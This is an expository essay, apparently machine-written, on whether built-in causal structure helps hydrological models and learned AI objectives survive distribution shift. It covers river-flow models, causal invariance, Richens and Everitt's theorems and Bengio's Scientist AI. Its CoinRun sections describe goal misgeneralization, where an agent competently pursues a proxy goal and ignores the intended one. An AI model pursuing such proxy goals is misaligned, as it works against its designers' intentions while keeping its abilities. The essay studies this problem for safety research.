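# Whether built-in causal structure makes learned objectives survive distribution shift

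## Two ways to fail outside the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone fits a model and those in which they later use it. Hydrologists face one whenever they project river flow in a warming climate. They adjust a model until the flow it simulates from decades of rainfall and temperature records matches the measured flow, and then they run it on warmer years. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, recreated this situation with past data from 918 catchments in Central Europe. A catchment is the land that drains to one point on a river. They fitted their models to the years 1960 to 1990 and evaluated them on 2000 to 2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. A model that fails in the warmer years might, for example, predict too little water in summer or put the spring flood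 in the wrong month.

Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training algorithm strengthens whatever earned reward, can fail in another way. CoinRun is a simple video game that generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

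Both systems score worse after the shift. The river model has become less accurate, whereas the CoinRun agent runs and jumps as well as before but uses those skills for something its designers did not intend. Environmental scientists have tested for decades whether models built on known mechanisms stay more accurate under such shifts than models that only learn patterns from data. Some AI researchers hope that building similar structure into an AI system would keep it pursuing the goal its designers intended.

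### New inputs and changed relations

Suppose a model predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$. In a covariate shift, how often each input value occurs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In a concept shift, the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For a model of river flow, a summer hotter than any on record is a new input value. Felling the forest in the catchment changes the relation, because the same rain on the same kind of day then produces a different flow. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Technical Note* that hydrologists expect their models to cope with unfamiliar weather but not with a physically altered catchment.

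The distinction is less clear when the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, because there are no old observations to compare the new relation with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is then ill-defined. If the record contains no day above 35 °C, data alone cannot settle how the river would previously have responded to such a day, so any extrapolation requires an assumption.

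Which variables the model contains also matters. Suppose that in cold decades a warm April day sends a lot of meltwater into the river, but in warm decades the snow has gone by April, so the same warm day adds none. The relation has changed for a model whose only inputs are today's rain and temperature. If the model also tracks the snowpack, the relation is unchanged and only the amount of snow is new. An invariant relation is one that stays the same across the conditions under consideration. In CoinRun, the link between touching the coin and getting the reward is invariant, while the link between reaching the right-hand end and getting the reward held in every training level but failed outside training.

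### Models with and without mechanisms

A mechanistic model (hydrologists also say "process-based") has equations that describe the processes thought to produce the outcome. About the smallest possible example treats a catchment as a single store of water. If $S$ is the water in the store, $P$ the rain, $E$ evaporation, $Q$ the outflow to the river and $T$ the temperature, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + P_t - E_t - Q_t, \qquad E_t = e\,T_t S_t, \qquad Q_t = k\,S_t .$$

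The first equation follows from the fact that water that enters has to stay or leave. The other two are guesses about how evaporation and drainage work, with two parameters, $e$ and $k$. Setting these parameters is called calibration. A modeller can measure the processes directly, for instance by timing how fast the river falls in a dry spell, or try values until the simulated flow matches the record.

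A statistical model learns the relation between inputs and outcomes from data, with no equations for what happens in between. The counterpart here is a regression,

$$Q_t = a + b\,P_t + c\,T_t ,$$

whose three coefficients come from past data. Nothing in it prevents a negative flow in a hot, dry month.

In an invented example, 1,000 mm of rain falls every year, $k = 0.6$ per year, $e = 0.05$ per year per degree, and the store has settled so that inflow equals outflow. The river then carries $1000 \times k/(k+eT)$ millimetres a year, which is 667 mm at 6 °C, 600 mm at 8 °C and 500 mm at 12 °C. A regression line through the two cooler values predicts only 467 mm at 12 °C, because it stays straight while the true response flattens as the store dries and has less water left to evaporate. The store model correctly predicts 500 mm because the example assumes that the river obeys the model's equations.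 If evaporation in a real catchment does not rise in proportion to temperature, the store model will also be wrong at high temperatures, and may do worse than the line.

In practice, hydrologists use larger versions of these models. HBV, a widely used Swedish model, represents snow, soil moisture and groundwater as connected buckets and conserves water throughout. The standard statistical model of river flow is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network for time series that can retain information from long stretches of past weather. Hybrid models combine mechanistic equations with a learned component. In the hybrid that Bohl and colleagues tested, an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV and the HBV equations compute the flow. This is like letting a neural network choose $k$ and $e$ for each catchment but not create or destroy water.

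Built-in structure is anything the designer fixes before training, such as which variables count, which of them affect which, the form of an equation, or a conserved quantity. It comes in degrees, and even the regression has some, because someone chose rain and temperature as the inputs. A structural causal model makes such choices explicit by giving each variable its own equation, as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. With noise terms added, the store equations become a structural causal model in which temperature and stored water cause evaporation, stored water causes outflow, and temperature affects the river only through the store. The regression doesn't specify any of these causal relations, and it would work equally well if temperature were merely correlated with whatever drives the flow.

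### Losing competence and keeping it for the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent's failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal. A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it in other conditions. "Get to the right-hand end" is a proxy for "get the coin". A trained system's learned objective is the goal that best describes what it competently pursues, whether or not its designers intended it. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like a written-down goal.

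The fault did not lie in the reward. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for exactly that. The training levels simply contained nothing that could tell the two goals apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this precisely. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if

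$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels never counts against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, however many of them there are. The dangerous kind of distribution shift is one where distinguishing levels are rare or absent in training and common afterwards. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with some coins placed at random, which made the failure less frequent.

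The same ambiguity arises outside video games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that is trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might end up predicting correctness or predicting the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they differ on adversarial code.

Reward falls after a distribution shift both when a policy misgeneralizes its goal and when it is merely incompetent. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the policy's behaviour after the shift. Under the first, the policy is an agent pursuing some goal, and the observed behaviour $\tau$ has probability $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, averaged over possible goals. Under the second, the policy is a device following a fixed rule without a goal, and $\tau$ has probability $p_{\rm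 dev}(\tau)$. They say a policy misgeneralizes its goal if reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested this calculation in a small grid maze, starting from a policy that reliably travels from a fixed start to a fixed target. One simulated policy kept going to the old target after the target moved. Another had only memorized its route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation gave the first a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second 0.07. They concede that the method does not scale, because the sums become intractable in large environments and plausible goals are hard to specify in advance. In CoinRun, they counted outcomes instead. They classed dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and missing the coin but reaching the end as goal misgeneralization.

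CoinRun levels end at a wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" predict the same behaviour. To find out which proxy the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they made the wall permeable. The agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. Two parts of one trained system had learned different proxies, which is a reason for some caution about speaking of a single learned objective.

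The two failures are worth distinguishing mostly because they carry different dangers. An incompetent system causes accidents, while a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its abilities to reach states its designers would never have chosen. Greater skill makes this second danger worse.

### How environmental modellers test extrapolation

Modellers can't yet check a projection of river flow in 2080 against the actual flow, so they test their models on existing records. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, ordered four such tests by difficulty. In the easiest, the split-sample test, modellers calibrate on one part of the record and check on another. In the proxy-basin test, they calibrate on one catchment and check on a neighbour. In the differential split-sample test, they choose two periods with contrasting climates, for example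 calibrating on wet years and checking on dry ones, or calibrating on cool years and checking on warm ones. The hardest test changes the catchment and the climate together.

The study by Bohl and colleagues amounts to that hardest test. They divided their catchments into five groups and predicted each group with models fitted to the other four, so every warm-period score for an LSTM or a hybrid comes from both a new climate and a new place. They also scored each catchment's five warmest years separately, which raised the median warming tested from 1.4 °C to 2.0 °C.

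Klemeš called even a fully successful result necessary but not sufficient for an adequate model. One reason is that the contrasts available in past records may be far smaller than the changes to come. Santos, Andréassian and colleagues (2025) report in *Lack of robustness of hydrological models* that performance commonly drops between the calibration and evaluation periods, and drops further the more the two climates differ. A small drop across a 1.4 °C difference is therefore weak evidence about how a model will perform across a 4 °C difference.

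A failed test is also hard to interpret. Nicolle and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fowler and co-workers, which found that the outcome depends on the calibration method and that it is difficult to tell which failures come from the model's structure. A model with the right equations but badly chosen parameters can fail just as a model with the wrong equations does. Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs no repeated calibration. The modeller takes one simulation of at least 20 years, computes the error in mean flow for each year, and sees whether it rises or falls with temperature or rainfall. If it does, the model is suspect in a climate with different temperature or rainfall.

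Hindcasting can test a model on the more distant past. For example, an ecologist can fit a model to where a tree species grows today, run it on the climate of several thousand years ago, and compare the result with fossil pollen. This tests the model on a much larger change in climate than any since thermometer records began. But both the ancient climate and the ancient range are reconstructions, so a mismatch may come from errors in either of them rather than from the model.

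Transfer to another region tests a model across space instead of time. Hydrologists need this kind of transfer because many rivers have no gauge, so they have to predict the flow using data from catchments that do. Predicting flow in an ungauged catchment is easier when its neighbours are gauged than when the whole region is left out of the training data. A warm region can also stand in for a warm future, but only imperfectly, because regions differ in soil, rock and vegetation as well as in climate.

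### Two scores and how to read them

Most river studies report one or both of two scores. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) divides the model's squared errors by the squared errors of a "model" that always predicts the average observed flow:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(Q^{\rm sim}_t - Q^{\rm obs}_t\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(Q^{\rm obs}_t - \overline{Q}^{\rm obs}\right)^2}.$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and there is no lower limit. The Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines three kinds of error:

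$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_{\rm sim}}{\sigma_{\rm obs}}-1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_{\rm sim}}{\mu_{\rm obs}}-1\right)^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\mu$ the mean. The three terms penalize bad timing, wrong variability and a wrong total amount of water. A perfect simulation again scores 1, but zero has no special meaning. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) calculated in *Technical note* that always predicting the average flow scores $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41.

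A KGE of 0.6 and an NSE of 0.6 therefore don't mean the same thing, and the two scores can disagree sharply. Knoben and colleagues took the measured flow of a steady river and added 0.45 mm a day throughout. The result had a KGE of 0.61 but an NSE of −0.95, which is worse than always predicting the mean flow. On a river with large swings in flow, adding 0.7 mm a day nearly doubled the total water, yet NSE was 0.96 and KGE was 0.03. For linear regression, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) proved in *Kling-Gupta linear regression* that no choice of coefficients maximizes both scores at once. Ordinary least squares gets the best NSE by damping the swings in flow, and restoring those swings raises KGE but lowers NSE.

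There is a further choice, and it matters more for questions about distribution shift. One can look at a model's score in the new conditions or at its accuracy loss, meaning the fall in the score between familiar and new conditions. Take two invented models and their NSE:

| | Cool period | Warm period | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

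Model B loses less accuracy, so it generalizes better in the sense used by Bohl and colleagues, who use "generalizability" for the change in accuracy. Model A still predicts the river's flow more accurately in the warm period. If both losses grew in proportion to the warming, which is not guaranteed, A would fall behind B only after about 2.6 times as much warming as the test contained. A model can also have a small loss because it performs poorly in both periods. Predicting each period's average flow, for example, scores an NSE of exactly 0 in both and so loses nothing. Santos and colleagues mention a 2018 variant of the differential test that takes performance into account to avoid selecting models that look robust but perform poorly.

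Accuracy loss can also mislead because the denominator of NSE is the variance of the observed flow, which can itself change with the climate. With a mean squared error of 1 and a variance of 5, NSE is 0.80. If the variance falls to 4, NSE falls to 0.75 even though the model's errors have not grown. This is one reason Williams (2025) urged hydrologists to replace both NSE and KGE with plain error measures. Knoben, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams 2025 friends dont let friends use NSE or KGE*, accept this concern but disagree with dropping the scores. The problem does not arise when models are compared on the same river over the same period, because the denominator is the same for all of them.

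### The question for learned objectives

River predictions are scored against measurements, and a low score reflects one kind of failure, inaccurate prediction. An agent's low score could mean either that it could not do the task or that it was doing a different one. The question of whether built-in structure helps after a distribution shift therefore has two parts: whether it helps a system keep predicting or acting competently, and whether it helps the system keep pursuing the intended goal.

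Some think causal structure carries over to new conditions because mechanisms stay the same when surface patterns change, and that a goal tied to the right causes will carry over too. Others think broad data help more than built-in structure, because designers' equations are always incomplete and varied training conditions expose the patterns and proxy goals that do not hold up. Still others think evidence about how well a system predicts reveals little about its goals, because a system can understand a new situation perfectly well and still pursue the wrong goal.

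## The view that causal structure carries over to new conditions

People who expect causal structure to carry over assume that the world consists of separate mechanisms. A warmer climate changes how much snow falls on a catchment, but not how quickly water drains through the gravel underneath. A model with separate components for snow and drainage can keep its drainage component in the warmer climate, whereas a regression that blends the two into a few coefficients may get all of them wrong. If they are right, a system built with the correct causes will make predictions that hold in conditions nobody has observed. They hope that an AI's goal would hold in the same way if it were tied to the right causes.

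### Why the relation to direct causes stays the same

The equation for each variable $V_i$ in a structural causal model has the form

$$V_i = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}(V_i),\, U_i\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(V_i)$ stands for its direct causes, or "parents", and $U_i$ for noise. The function and its noise together make up the variable's mechanism. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe a distribution shift as a change in the function or the noise of some variables, while the other mechanisms stay as they were.

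This description is useful only if mechanisms can change one at a time. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues made that principle central to *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They hold that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. They also conjecture that most natural shifts alter only a few mechanisms at once.

Invariance then follows quickly. If the noise terms are independent, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor per mechanism:

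$$p(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_i p\big(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(v_i)\big).$$

If new conditions alter the mechanism of one variable, only that variable's factor changes. A predictor that uses all the direct causes of $Y$ and nothing else learns the factor for the outcome, $p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}(y))$, which stays the same unless the mechanism of $Y$ itself changes.

A predictor that relies on an effect of $Y$ has no such protection. If $Y$ causes $X_2$, Bayes' rule gives $p(y \mid x_2) = p(x_2 \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x_2)$. So $p(y \mid x_2)$ depends on the mechanism that turns $Y$ into $X_2$ and on how common each value of $Y$ is, and it can change if either does.

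The argument assumes that the modeller has measured all the direct causes. If a river model omits snowpack, the relation between April warmth and flow changes even though no mechanism has changed. A hidden common cause of $Y$ and one of its parents causes a similar problem, because the noise terms are then no longer independent. A modeller also can't infer from invariance alone what the relation looks like at values outside the record.

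The independence of mechanisms is also doubtful when the system contains people. A dam operator who learns that the snow now melts earlier will change the release schedule, so one mechanism changes in response to another. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that assuming independent mechanisms is equivalent to assuming that the data-generating process contains no agents. This assumption is a serious restriction for AI systems that work among people.

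Where the principle holds, relearning should also be faster, since a causal model needs to update only the part that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) studies the case of one cause and one effect, and shows that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

### What the causal predictor gains and gives up

An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Let $X_1$ be rainfall, $Y$ the flow of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a flow sensor, all expressed as deviations from their averages:

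$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = aY + N_2 .$$

Rainfall and $N_Y$ each have variance 1, $N_2$ has variance 0.25, and $a$ is the sensor's sensitivity, which equals 1 in training. The modeller wants to estimate $Y$.

The best estimate from rain alone is $\hat Y = X_1$. Its error is $N_Y$, which gives a mean squared error of 1. That value does not depend on $a$, so it stays the same whatever happens to the sensor.

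With both inputs, the modeller can predict the flow much more accurately in training. The error variance is 1 when estimating the flow from rain and 0.25 when estimating it from the sensor, so the best combination gives the sensor four times the weight: $\hat Y = 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$. Its mean squared error is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$.

Now the sensitivity changes and the modeller keeps the old weights. Substituting the two equations into the estimate gives

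$$Y - \hat Y = 0.8(1-a)X_1 + (1-0.8a)N_Y - 0.8N_2,$$

and because the three terms are independent, their variances add up to the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a) = 0.64(1-a)^2 + (1-0.8a)^2 + 0.16 .$$

| Sensitivity $a$ | Rain only | Rain and sensor, old weights | Rain and sensor, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
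| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1 | 5.96 | 0.20 |

When the sensor has lost half its sensitivity, the two-input predictor is much less accurate than before and the causal predictor is unaffected, but the two-input predictor is still the more accurate of the two. The causal predictor does better only if the sensor loses more than about two thirds of its sensitivity, or if the sensitivity rises above about 1.93. As long as nothing changes, the causal predictor's error is 0.8 higher. A modeller who thinks the sensor will either stay as it is or reverse completely should ignore the sensor only if the chance of reversal is above roughly 14%. Even a reversed sensor is useful if the modeller notices the reversal, since refitting the weights brings the error back down to 0.2.

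The two-input predictor does better, however, if the change is in the mechanism of the flow itself. Suppose the flow starts to fall with rain, so that $Y = -X_1 + N_Y$, while the sensor keeps working. The rain-only predictor now has an error of 5, while the two-input predictor has an error of 0.36 because the sensor measures the flow whatever caused it. Relying on causes alone protects a predictor against changes in every mechanism except the outcome's own, and makes it more vulnerable to changes in that one. To choose between the two predictors, a modeller needs some idea of which mechanism is likely to change.

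Kostin and colleagues studied how much causal knowledge helps when there is plenty of data from the old conditions and a few labelled examples from the new ones. In their example, a doctor's model has to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. The relation between the disease and its causes stays the same. One group of symptoms shifts with skin tone, and the modeller doesn't know whether another group does too. Leaving out the uncertain symptoms is safe, but the model may predict better with them if they have not shifted.

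For linear models, Kostin and colleagues proved when a few new examples are enough to tell which of $M$ candidate predictors to use. Given enough old data and a limited shift in the inputs, the candidates' errors in the new conditions must differ by at least the order of $\log M / n$, where $n$ is the number of new examples. If the differences are smaller, no method can reliably exploit the causal knowledge. Causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts because they produce large differences. In the river example, likewise, the two predictors' errors differ by almost 5 when the sensor reverses and hardly at all near $a = 0.32$.

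### Finding the causes by comparing environments

So far the modeller knew that rain was the cause and the sensor reading the effect. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen reversed the invariance argument to find unknown causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires data from several environments that differ in some mechanisms but share the mechanism of $Y$. The analyst tests whether each subset of the candidate variables has the same relation to $Y$ in all the environments. In the linear case, the test is whether the same coefficients and the same spread of errors fit everywhere. The analyst keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

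The true set of direct causes should pass, so any variable common to all the passing subsets must belong to the true set. If the analyst tests at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly naming any variable as a cause is at most 5%.

Rain and sensor give four subsets: the empty subset, rain alone, sensor alone, and both. Suppose the analyst has one environment with $a = 1$ and another with $a = 0.5$. The flow has the same distribution in both, so the empty subset passes, and so does rain. These two subsets have nothing in common, so the analyst can name no cause. If rainfall is also more variable in the second environment, the flow becomes more variable too and the empty subset fails. Only rain now passes, and the analyst can name it as a cause. If instead rainfall varies between environments and the sensor stays the same, both "rain" and "rain and sensor" pass. The analyst again names rain, but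 has no warning that the sensor might fail later. The result depends on whether the environments differ in the right respects. Defenders of broad data point out that this has often been a problem for causal predictors on real data.

This view's best argument about goals uses the same reasoning. In CoinRun, only the coin has an invariant link to the reward. Given levels with varied coin positions, an invariance test would rule out the end of the level as an explanation of reward and keep the coin. Without such levels, a designer who knows the game could impose the constraint that reward depends only on touching the coin. In either case, a system that estimates reward from its direct cause would keep assigning value to the coin wherever it was placed.

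For this to work, the system needs a variable for "coin", but the CoinRun agent receives only pixels. Causal representation learning, which Schölkopf and colleagues set out, is the attempt to learn such variables and the causal relations between them from raw data. The agent must also act on its estimate of reward, and there is some reason to doubt that it would, because the part of the original CoinRun agent that estimated reward and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies.

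### What an agent must know to stay competent

Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that copes with enough different shifts has learned a causal model, even if none was built in. Many capable AI systems have no explicit causal model built in, but any robust behaviour they show may still depend on a learned one.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own. The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable's value without regard to any other variable, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant. Random mixtures of these changes also count. The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier and the result stronger, because an agent that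 manages without this information could also manage with it.

Several assumptions do the work:

- The utility function is known.
- The variables take finitely many values and include all common causes.
- The decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects utility. Classifying an image satisfies this condition, and steering a robot usually does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment is distributed. Otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about it.

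If an agent acts optimally after every such shift, then for almost all environments its policies determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of utility. The exceptions are environments with finely tuned parameters, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ instead of zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When $\delta$ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

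The proof relies on finding the exact point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent decides whether to issue a flood warning. It earns 1 for warning before a flood or staying silent when there is none, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter wants to recover $p$, the probability of a flood when someone sets the snowpack to "heavy". The agent warns when the snowpack is heavy. The experimenter then offers a mixture in which, with probability $q$, the snowpack is heavy and the river is left alone, and with probability $1-q$, someone prevents the flood. The chance of a flood is $qp$, so an optimal agent warns only while $qp > \tfrac12$. If it stops warning when $q$ drops below 0.625, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

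With light snow the agent stays silent, so the experimenter mixes in a guaranteed flood instead. The chance of no flood is now $q(1-p)$, and if the agent switches at $q = 0.556$, $p$ is about 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so snowpack affects floods. The experimenter can use these probabilities to study the causes of snowpack, and continue backwards until the model covers everything upstream of utility. Richens and Everitt tried this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, recovering the causal models from the agents' decisions and measuring how the errors depended on regret.

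In this result, the agent has "learned" the causal model in the sense that someone who could observe its policy under all the shifts could calculate the model from that policy. This doesn't imply that the network stores anything like a graph or reasons with one.

The theorem supports the view that causal knowledge matters, but it gives less support for building that knowledge in. It applies however the agent was trained, so an agent that became robust through varied experience alone would have learned the causal model without a designer's help. The case for building in causal structure is stronger when the agent cannot learn it from the data. Richens and Everitt describe a classifier trained on pairs of features and labels. Even with unlimited pairs from a single environment, it is generally impossible to tell whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Without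 further assumptions, no training method can then guarantee low regret under all shifts. Building in a designer's knowledge of the causal direction is one way to supply the missing information.

### Extensions of the theorem

The restriction to decisions that do not change the environment excluded most of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their proof covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves around an industrial plant and uses tools.

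Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced varied conditions with varied goals. Their agent can see the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and receives goals made up of sequences of at most $n$ sub-goals. Its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's behaviour with

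$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.24 when the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and about 0.07 when it can handle 101. If an agent aims only at the immediate result of its next action, an observer can recover nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even from optimal policies. Since the rules of the environment stay fixed, this result concerns an agent's ability to take on new goals and does not directly address distribution shift. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent receives a label for its situation. The agent sees only its own history, so any knowledge of the world has to be in its memory.

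In the opposite direction, Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy after a shift, and that small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops this into a planning method for agents that cannot observe everything. The agent tracks its uncertainty about both the state of the world and the shift that has occurred.

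The practical benefit of a built-in graph is less clear. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of a causal mask, which fixes in advance which variables in a learned model may influence which others. A correct mask made no difference when only the agents' policies changed, and helped most when the joint state of the system shifted. It also limited the spread of errors when the model could observe only part of the state. When the whole state was observable, a model without the graph, trained on the same data, did equally well in new conditions.

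### The same knowledge serves any goal

All these results concern competence at a given goal. Regret is measured against a utility function, so the theorem assumes that the agent still does well by that function after every shift, and derives causal knowledge from this. An agent that reliably reached the right-hand end of every CoinRun level would satisfy the same assumption for a different utility function and would need to know just as much about walls, enemies and jumping.

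The converse result makes this plainer, since someone with the causal model of an environment can find the best policy for any utility function over its variables. In the triangle that Richens and colleagues lay out, planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method recovers a world model from a policy and a goal. A world model by itself yields neither of the other two. Under the theorem's assumptions, causal knowledge is therefore necessary for robust competence, but it does not supply the intended goal. Critics of the whole approach build on this limitation.

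Richens and Everitt see an indirect benefit for safety. Researchers have used causal models to define harm, deception, manipulation and intent, but some doubt that anyone can obtain the models these definitions require. If sufficiently capable agents must contain such models, safety researchers could in principle extract them from the agents. A designer could then check what an agent expects its actions to cause, which may help even if the agent's goal is wrong.

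### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed this view most fully in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system based on a world model that generates causal theories to explain data. It would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats it as the most holistic available framework for making AI safe by design. Bengio founded LawZero, which started work in Montreal in mid-2025, to build this kind of AI. Philanthropists gave it $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

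A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the group's formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, defined by starting with a broad range of causal models, giving more initial weight to shorter ones, and reweighting them all by how well they explain a fixed set of data. The design also builds in the carry-over view by requiring every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable, so that a forecast for 2030 has to use mechanisms that past data have already constrained. Bengio and colleagues justify this requirement by assuming that causal laws do not change over time.

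That part of the design is meant to make the Predictor accurate. To keep it from acquiring goals, *AI Safety* (2026) relies mainly on how the data would be prepared and how the Predictor would be trained. Most text would enter the data only as a record that somebody said something. In the paper's example, a company calls its product safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. The Predictor should learn to explain people's claims and ambitions without adopting them. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about. If a forecast of a bank run would itself start the run, the Predictor may predict that effect but must never be rewarded for causing it. If a task requires action, separate code that people can inspect would propose the actions,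 and the Predictor would estimate their risk of harm so that the code could block the dangerous ones.

This differs from the hope described for CoinRun. Scientist AI would avoid goal misgeneralization mainly because nobody trains the Predictor to achieve outcomes, and only secondarily because it has the right causal model.

Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

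$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R .$$

They group randomly initialized Predictors by training loss and define $R$ as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous turns per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be $10^{-20000}$.

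They present that number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Still, the intuition is weakest where it relies on independence, because a single learned tendency, such as underrating the risk to one type of user, could produce thousands of the required errors together. Such a tendency would raise $R$ if it were common at initialization and $C$ if training favoured it. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm, but they acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

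As of 2026, the theory is much more developed than the experimental evidence. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting raw text but have no finished algorithm for it, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and assume that a correct causal model is among the candidates. The safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, so an honest Predictor could still miss a hazard that its data barely cover. The design also calls for training the Predictor without starting from an existing language model, although they suggest fine-tuning one as an early test of the idea.

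The guarantee covers only the Predictor, not agents that people build around it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero also intends the system to monitor and block other companies' models. Such a monitor could stop a model from acting on a proxy goal, but the model would still have the goal.

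## The view that broad data do more than causal structure

Scientist AI's designers expect causal mechanisms to last and distrust other patterns. Many machine-learning researchers think this distrust does more harm than good. For example, diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure. A model that predicts diabetes only from its causes cannot use blood pressure, even though high blood pressure probably predicts diabetes about as well in one region as in another.

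Supporters of this view also think that a learner can learn which patterns last if its data are varied enough. Suppose that in a set of photographs 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier can then get 95% right from the background alone. If someone adds photographs from barns, beaches and zoos until the background no longer predicts the animal, relying on the background no longer improves the classifier's accuracy in training, and nobody has to specify what makes an animal a cow.

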